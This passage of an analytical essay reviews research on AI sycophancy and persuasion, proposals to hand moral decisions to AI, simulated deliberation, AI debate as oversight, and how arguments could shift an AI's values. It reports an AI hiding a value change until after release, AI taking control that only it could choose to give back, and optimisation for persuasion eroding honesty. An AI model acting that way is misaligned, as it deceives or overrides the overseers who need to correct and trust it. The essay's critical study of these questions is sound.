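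Sycophancy instead makes people less likely to change their minds. In the imagined conflicts, where other people had judged the user to be in the wrong, it made users less likely to recognise their mistake, which lowers *a*. It presumably also stops some people who are right from giving in, which would lower *b*, but the experiments didn't test this. If *a* falls from 0.06 to 0.03 and *b* from 0.04 to 0.02, the long-run share stays at 60%. But a group that starts with 20% of its members in the right reaches only 36% after ten rounds, instead of 46%, and mistakes might take twice as long to correct.

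The effects on policy views faded within months, so a single conversation may matter less than these figures imply. Daily use could have a larger effect, but the experiments didn't test that.

### Systems with different instructions

These experiments may mostly show what AI does when told to win an argument or flatter its user, and developers could give it better instructions. There is good evidence that instructions matter. Both chatbots in Cheng and colleagues' live experiment were versions of GPT-4o, but because their instructions differed by a few words, one increased people's certainty and the other made them more willing to apologise. However, the critical version criticised everyone, and an AI has to criticise selectively to help people find the right view. The critical version would have pressed a user who had done nothing wrong just as hard, which might raise *b* as well as *a*.

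In the 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues trained some models to imitate successful persuasive conversations. This raised the share of accurate claims by almost five percentage points without significantly changing persuasiveness. Together with the model that gained nothing from making up information, this suggests that honest AI doesn't have to be less persuasive. In the 2026 study, some models made more accurate claims than the human persuaders, so AI could leave people better informed if it replaced misleading campaigners.

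But the same 2025 study also shows that honesty can suffer when developers aim for something else. When a system chose whichever reply it predicted would be most persuasive, open models became 2.3 points more persuasive, but the share of their claims that were accurate fell by 2.2 percentage points, even though no one had asked for falsehoods. Training on users' ratings could encourage sycophancy in the same way, since people in Cheng and colleagues' experiments rated the agreeable replies higher.

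Users may not notice when an AI is too agreeable, so they may not demand a better one. In a 2025 preprint by Cheng and colleagues, people described an agreeable AI with words like "objective" and "fair" about as often as they did a critical one.

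## Whether AI can judge moral arguments, and whether to hand the judgment over

People often fail to tell good moral advice from advice that merely suits them. One response is to let AI make the decisions instead of advising people. *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) argues that AI should eventually make most high-stakes decisions, provided that it does moral philosophy and changes its values when it finds good reasons to. Bentham's Bulldog is the pen name of Matthew Adelstein, a utilitarian blogger who wrote the essay as a visiting scholar at Forethought.

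### The case for a handover

His case rests on virtue, intelligence and speed. Evolution shaped people without regard to morality, while developers can train AI with moral aims in mind, so he sees little limit to how compassionate or scrupulous it could become. A much more intelligent system could also answer questions that may be too hard for people, such as how to divide the resources of space without wasting most of them on competition. Speed matters because some threats may develop faster than any person can respond.

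These reasons would also support keeping people in charge and giving them a wise AI advisor, but he thinks people would ignore its advice. Those who conclude that eating meat is wrong, or that they should give most of their income to charity, rarely act on that conclusion. But the American students who studied the ethics of eating meat bought somewhat less of it afterwards.

He compares a human veto over a wiser AI to a beginner's veto over Magnus Carlsen's chess moves. But we know Carlsen is better than the beginner because chess games have winners. An AI with unusual moral views has no comparable record of being right, so a person who overrules it can't tell whether its moral judgment is better than hers.

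He thinks getting moral theory right matters a great deal, because plausible theories disagree so widely about a large future. Total utilitarians add up everyone's wellbeing. Critical-level theorists think an extra life makes the world better only if its wellbeing is above some threshold, so they subtract that threshold from each person's wellbeing before adding up the results. The table applies both theories to the populations from Parfit's Repugnant Conclusion, with a threshold of 5.

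| Theory | Ten billion people at 100 | Two trillion people at 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Total utilitarianism | 1,000 billion | 2,000 billion |
| Critical level of 5 | 950 billion | −8,000 billion |

If the critical-level theory is correct, an AI that followed total utilitarianism could create a world much worse than an empty one. Bentham's Bulldog concludes that people are unlikely to get such questions right on their own. He guesses that a future guided by a compromise between reasonable theories would be less than a tenth as good as the best future, and that a future guided by no moral aim would be less than a tenth as good as the compromise.

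The same table is a reason for caution. People left to themselves probably wouldn't create two trillion barely happy lives, because few of them want to. An AI system that efficiently pursued a mistaken theory could do more harm than people who never pursued any theory consistently.

### Conditions and lost votes

He doesn't recommend a handover now. He first wants strong evidence that the AI isn't hiding aims of its own. Its preferences should be stable and change only for good reasons, and it should be willing to keep revising its values. Before it takes over most decisions, it should be far more intelligent than people and have done well with smaller decisions, such as those in running a company. For a time, people should make the big decisions in consultation with it. It must also be good at philosophy, which he suggests checking with benchmarks and by asking professional philosophers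 whether it is better than the best of them.

To stop a company or government from installing an AI to serve its own interests, he suggests requiring the leading systems of rival developers to agree on any plan. He would also like a legal procedure for people to take power back after an early handover. But he says a handover eventually means giving AI control of the legal system, so the procedure would work only if the AI chose to honour it.

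One objection to handing moral judgment over to AI is that people would lose most of their say over the future. He replies that nearly all future minds may be digital, and that a world run by people might give them no rights. Giving digital minds the vote would also hand over power, because they could greatly outnumber humans. He adds that people could keep control of the solar system while AI decided what to do with the rest of the universe. He also suspects that democratic participation matters only because it leads to better decisions, since we don't think people who know nothing about cancer should help decide which treatments to develop.

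The reply about digital minds assumes that they will have interests, which nobody yet knows how to establish. If they can be copied, giving each copy a vote would also give great influence to whoever designed the original. The cancer example is about means, since patients and oncologists both want the patients to survive. Disagreement about whether quality of life should count in allocating kidneys is partly about ends, and it is much harder to identify experts on ends. A community's claim to settle its own moral questions is strongest when those questions are about ends.

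### What people would want if they knew more

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) proposed a more cautious kind of delegation. He begins with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he doesn't know that the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would follow his instructions without helping him. The AI Yudkowsky proposed would work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wish they were, and had matured together. It would then act where those wishes agreed.

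Yudkowsky names three things that make such a prediction less trustworthy. Spread means a person's future wishes are unpredictable. Muddle means they conflict, as when someone would complain whether or not he got a banana. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the wishes to the person as he is now. All three should make the AI more reluctant to act, and they should weaken instructions to do something much more than instructions not to. If our distant future selves would probably value cheesecake enormously for reasons we can't grasp, he says, the AI shouldn't fill people's lives with cheesecake, but it probably should stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes that exist.

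Under this rule, the galaxy-sized descendant in Carlsmith's example couldn't make him build its world of light and tiny mirrors, but it might be able to stop him from filling the universe with happy puppies. When humanity's wishes are too chaotic to predict, the AI should stop, visibly and safely. Suppose it found that, after reflection, 55% of people would want each kidney to go to the best match and 45% would want waiting time to decide, with strong feelings on both sides. It would have little basis for changing the existing allocation rule. A strong, settled wish held by 10% of people can also cancel a weak, confused one held by 60%.

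Bentham's Bulldog would have AI follow the moral truth, if it finds any, even where people object. Yudkowsky's AI would follow human wishes, so it would miss any moral truth that those wishes don't lead to. It would protect animals only as far as people would come to care about them. Anthropic combines the two ideas in its published guidelines for its model Claude, which Bentham's Bulldog quotes with approval. Anthropic hopes Claude will follow a true universal ethics if there is one, and otherwise the consensus that would emerge as humanity's moral traditions develop.

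Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* recommends Yudkowsky's idea only to developers who are extremely confident that they can align an AI to complicated goals. The idea also requires an AI that can predict what billions of people would think after changes that none of them have gone through.

### A simulated public

In *A proposal for importing society's values*, Jan Leike (2023), an alignment researcher then at OpenAI, suggested a version that developers could begin to build with existing language models. Developers would first collect questions that involve values, such as how a chatbot should answer someone who asks about abortion. They would pay people from varied backgrounds to discuss these questions with AI help, and record the discussions along with a page or two about each person's life and views. They would then train a language model to imitate what someone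 with a given background would say. For each new question, the model would play a panel of such people, who would debate it and either vote or look for a compromise.

Simulated deliberation is attractive because a reasonably representative panel of real people costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, and users ask a chatbot millions of questions about values. Leike imagines a button that users could press to object to an answer, which would start a simulated discussion they could read or join. He doesn't want simulations to replace human decisions on important matters, and he wants developers to keep comparing the simulated verdicts with those of real panels. That comparison makes his plan much easier to test than Yudkowsky's.

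He acknowledges that most people would never take part in it, that nobody would be responsible for a bad decision, and that the result would depend heavily on how the system combined the votes. In 2023 he also thought it was technically hard to simulate people changing their minds. This last weakness matters most, because without changes of mind the panel would only measure the opinions its members started with.

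The simulated public would also be stuck with present values. To capture moral progress, developers would have to wait until real people changed their views and then record the new ones. A panel trained on British discussions in 1750 would have kept accepting slavery until someone updated it. Developers could make the simulated people cleverer, but Leike points out that people's values tend to change as they become better educated. At some point the cleverer version would no longer represent the original person, and nobody has a rule for deciding when.

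*Can LLMs advance democratic values?* (2024) makes a different objection, that language models shouldn't automate the parts of democracy that are valuable in themselves. Leike's plan mostly avoids this objection as long as the simulations are used only to decide how chatbots behave. The objection would apply if a government started using the simulations because real consultations were slow.

### How AI judges everyday dilemmas

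An AI that governs has to recognise which arguments deserve to succeed, whereas a simulated public only has to predict how people respond to them. There is some evidence about how models respond to each other's moral reasons.

Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025), in *Deliberative Dynamics and Value Alignment in LLM Debates*, used the 1,000 posts that had most divided readers of the Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Two language models each gave a verdict with reasons. If they disagreed, each read the other's answer and could reconsider, for up to four rounds. Their instructions were to find the correct verdict and not to change it just to agree. The table shows how often each model changed its first verdict.

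| Pair | Share of posts on which each changed its verdict |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet | GPT 3.1%, Claude 28.2% |
| GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash | GPT 0.6%, Gemini 41.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash | Claude 34.1%, Gemini 33.3% |

GPT's first verdict cleared the writer of blame in about 80% of cases, compared with just over half for the other two models, and its reasons more often concerned personal autonomy and boundaries. Because GPT hardly ever changed its verdict, when a pair that included it reached agreement, they usually settled on GPT's original verdict. A user who consulted two models to get a balanced view would often have received only GPT's view.

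When the models spoke in turn, GPT and Gemini conformed to the other speakers much more than Claude did. So GPT seems to have resisted changing verdicts it had already given, but to have been easily swayed before giving one. The quality of the reasons can't explain that difference, because speaking second doesn't make the other side's reasons better. Order also affects professional philosophers' judgments, so this doesn't show that the models were worse than people. Newer models have since replaced all three. The study also can't show whether GPT was right to keep its verdicts, because thousands of readers disagreed about these cases.

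Even identical copies of a model can change their moral judgments by discussing a case with each other. Keshmirian and colleagues (2025) had six models judge dilemmas alone and then in groups of two or three copies that discussed each case for six rounds. In groups, all six models became more willing to accept direct harm to one person to help several, although GPT-4.1 did so only in groups of three. Their judgments didn't change significantly when the harm was indirect.

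The copies had no new facts to share, and their training was the same. They may have thought of new arguments as they talked, as people do. But in further tests, the groups either gave moral rules less weight or became more impartial between strangers and people close to them, depending on the model. Keshmirian and colleagues think human groups shift for a different reason, though it is unclear whether human groups shift at all. A simulated public with the models' tendency could agree to sacrifice a patient whom the people it imitates would have protected.

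People nevertheless think highly of AI's moral advice. In a 2025 study by Danica Dillion and colleagues, Americans rated advice from GPT-4o as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than advice from The Ethicist, a New York Times column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. These ratings are weak evidence that the advice is good, since people in the sycophancy experiments also preferred replies that took their side.

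Philosophers' assessments would be more informative. In *Can AI do philosophy?*, Bentham's Bulldog ranks current models below doctoral students in philosophy and above most undergraduates, though this is one philosophically trained reader's impression. A proper test could score whether a model finds a hidden ambiguity or an invalid step in an argument, but not whether it is right to accept the Repugnant Conclusion.

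### Debate before a human judge

AI researchers have a related problem whenever a system knows more than the person checking its work. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed having two AIs argue for opposite answers in front of a human judge. Each tries to expose the other's mistakes, and the dispute narrows until it depends on one small point the judge can check. The method depends on lies being harder to defend than to expose.

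Researchers can test this on questions whose answers they already know. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues had language models debate questions about stories that the judges hadn't read. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without a debate. When the researchers made the debaters more persuasive, judges became better at finding the truth. The toy model of persuasion would produce this result if stronger arguments raised *a* more than *b*, which they don't seem to do when only one side argues.

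Salman Rahman and colleagues (2025) asked people to judge claims about Covid-19 and climate change, on which many already had strong opinions. People judged the claims 4% to 10% more accurately after hearing two AIs argue opposite sides than after talking to a single AI advisor. Debate also helped people who were sceptical of mainstream science, though it helped them less than others, so it can counter some motivated reasoning.

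In both studies, the researchers knew the correct answer from the story or the scientific evidence. But if two AIs debated the Repugnant Conclusion in front of Nadia, who rejects it, they would soon narrow the dispute to whether her reaction to two trillion poor lives is evidence about their value. Nadia would say it is, so the AI arguing against the conclusion would win. If Tom were the judge, the other AI would win. Both judges would understand their disagreement better, but no experimenter could mark either verdict as correct.

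Debate is still useful for the factual parts of a moral dispute. Two AIs could have argued about whether Canada's existing system already covered quality of life, and a transplant doctor could have checked which one was right.

### The missing answer key

The same problem affects training. Developers can improve a model's mathematics by rewarding answers that match a known solution. Moral questions have no agreed solutions, so the reward has to come from people's approval, or from another AI that has learned what people approve of. The model will therefore learn its raters' standards, whether they reason like Nadia or like Tom. The dispute over standards then becomes a dispute about whom to hire as raters, with the same regress. Training on approval may also teach the model to sound right even when it is wrong, since people are poor at noticing when a persuasive AI makes false claims.

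Bentham's Bulldog accepts that getting AI to find the right moral answers is the hardest part of his proposal, and puts the chance that the world could in principle build such AI at about 60%. He argues that people already know things they can't verify, such as that a star still exists after it has receded beyond the visible universe. In his view, evolution didn't select for that kind of knowledge, so it must be a by-product of general intelligence, and AI might acquire it the same way. He concedes that reasoning might only make an AI's beliefs more coherent, without correcting mistaken starting points.

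In one of his plans, philosophers would grade AIs on the quality of their reasoning, whatever their conclusions, until the AIs were somewhat better than the graders. Those AIs would then grade the next generation, and so on. The plan relies on people often being able to recognise philosophy that is better than their own. Most philosophers, for example, can see that Parfit is very good even though they can't match him.

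Errors could build up from one generation to the next. If each generation has, say, a 95% chance of passing on sound standards, the chance that ten in a row do so is about 60% (0.95^10). Reasoning is also hard to grade separately from conclusions when people disagree about what counts as good reasoning. Tom thinks it is a mistake to trust a gut reaction to an unimaginable number, so he would give Nadia a low mark for doing so.

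Another plan, from the researcher Carl Shulman, is to test AIs on subjects where answers can be checked. Developers would train several AIs to reason in different ways, some giving more weight to intuitions about cases and others to simple theories. They would see which did best in mathematics, science and forecasting, and then ask those about ethics. This could eliminate AIs that reason badly about everything. But Nadia and Tom might be equally good at forecasting elections, and their forecasts wouldn't test the point they disagree about. A habit of reasoning that leads to the truth in physics also may not do so in ethics, as Carlsmith says of favoring simplicity.

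In more recent writing, Carlsmith considers AIs that do philosophy as humans would. Developers with that aim could compare an AI's reasoning with human reasoning, which they can observe, instead of with a moral truth that they can't. They could rule out a system that reached its conclusions in ways no person would accept, but they couldn't use the comparison to choose between Nadia and Tom, who both reason as humans do.

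### Arguments that change an AI's values

An AI that revises its values in response to good arguments may also revise them in response to bad ones. Dale and Saad (2024) examine this risk through evolutionary debunking arguments in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*. Suppose you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, and then learn that someone gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. The belief could still be true, but you no longer have a good reason to hold it. Debunking arguments apply the same reasoning to moral beliefs shaped by natural selection. If people favour their own group because doing so helped their ancestors survive, their feeling that the group matters more is poor evidence that it does.

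Philosophers have used such arguments against different views. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer use one against egoism, but think it does not undermine concern for everyone's good. Joshua Greene uses another against the view that some acts are wrong whatever their results, and François Jaquet uses one against the preference for humans over animals. Sharon Street argues that evolution would undermine nearly all our values if moral facts were independent of us, and concludes that moral facts depend on our attitudes. Experts disagree about which of these arguments work, so developers have no agreed set of correct responses to train an AI on.

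Human feedback doesn't fill the gap, because an ordinary adult can't reliably recognise the right response to a debunking argument. Dale and Saad mention a simulated robot that learned to do a backflip from about a thousand human judgments of which of two attempts looked more like one, but even people who can't do a backflip can recognise one. Splitting the work among many AIs helps only a little. An AI could check whether a debunking argument is valid, but whether its premises are true depends on questions in ethics, the theory of knowledge and the philosophy of science that are hard to settle separately.

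Hiding the arguments from the AI wouldn't work for long, because a capable system could find or reinvent them after its release. Training it to accept a few of them is also risky. If it learns that favouring one's own species is a tribal bias, it might decide that caring specially about friends and family is one too. It might apply the same reasoning to its own values, since people gave it those values for reasons of their own. It might also hide a change of values until after its release, as a child in a strict religious home might keep her doubts to herself until she leaves.

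Dale and Saad conclude that an AI should err on the side of changing its values too little, while remaining open to correction by people. Responding badly to an argument for changing its values could make a safe AI dangerous, while responding well wouldn't make a dangerous AI safe. This is a serious problem for Bentham's Bulldog, who wants AIs that sometimes reach moral conclusions people reject, because people can't tell from the outside whether such an AI has found a moral truth they resist or fallen for a clever mistake. But caution can also cause harm. If an AI with the values of 1780 had waited for its owners to correct it, enslaved people would have suffered from the delay.

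As a safeguard, they propose a version of the moral parliament made up of AIs with different training or outlooks, which can act only when most or all of them agree. They suggest a small test in which researchers would further train three copies of GPT-4 to respond like a utilitarian, a deontologist and a defender of common sense. The researchers would show all three fabricated evidence that evolution explains away the belief that early death is bad. The models would then vote on whether to kill someone in exchange for a slightly larger budget, without being told that the person doesn't exist. A single vote against would prevent the killing.

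The design makes sense where doing nothing is safe, but Dale and Saad admit that it is much less appealing in combat or on a motorway. Three copies of one model may also remain more alike than their extra training would lead us to expect. The copies that Keshmirian and colleagues tested all moved in the same direction once they began to talk to each other, which is a reason to have the members of such a parliament vote separately.

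### Checks without an answer key

Researchers can still catch some bad moral reasoning. The simplest way is to test for coherence by giving an AI the same dilemma in many wordings and orders and checking whether its verdicts change for no good reason. If they do, the AI has no settled judgment for people to defer to. Passing the test is little evidence of good judgment, however, since an agent that consistently tried to maximise suffering would pass too.

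It would be more impressive if an AI found new objections that convinced the people whose views they challenged. Researchers could use history to test for this ability. In 1963, Edmund Gettier published a three-page paper with counterexamples to the view that knowledge is justified true belief, and most philosophers soon accepted them. Researchers could train a model only on text from before 1963 and see whether it finds similar counterexamples. For ethics, they could train a model only on text from before the campaign against the slave trade, ask it to look for serious wrongs in the society of that time, and see whether it names slavery.

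There may be too little text from that period to train a capable model, and the text would include some early critics of slavery whom the model could copy. Success would show only that an AI can reach moral conclusions we have already reached. But an AI that couldn't do that would be a poor choice to govern the future.

Bentham's Bulldog would also look for agreement between AIs that developers have trained in different ways, and treat it as evidence that they are right. Suppose three AIs each have an 80% chance of being right about a yes-or-no moral question. If their errors are independent, all three are right 51.2% of the time and all three are wrong 0.8% of the time, so when they agree, they are right about 98% of the time. If similar training makes them always give the same answer on 30% of questions, and their errors on the rest are independent, they are right about 90% of the time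 when they agree, which is still better than the 80% for any one of them.

The calculation depends on each AI having an 80% chance of being right. If each has only a 40% chance and their errors are independent, they are right in just 23% of the cases where they agree. A forecaster can use past performance to find out which of these situations she is in. A government that required rival systems to agree before it handed over power would need some other reason to believe that each was usually right. On questions like the Repugnant Conclusion, nobody has yet found a reason that both Nadia and Tom would accept.
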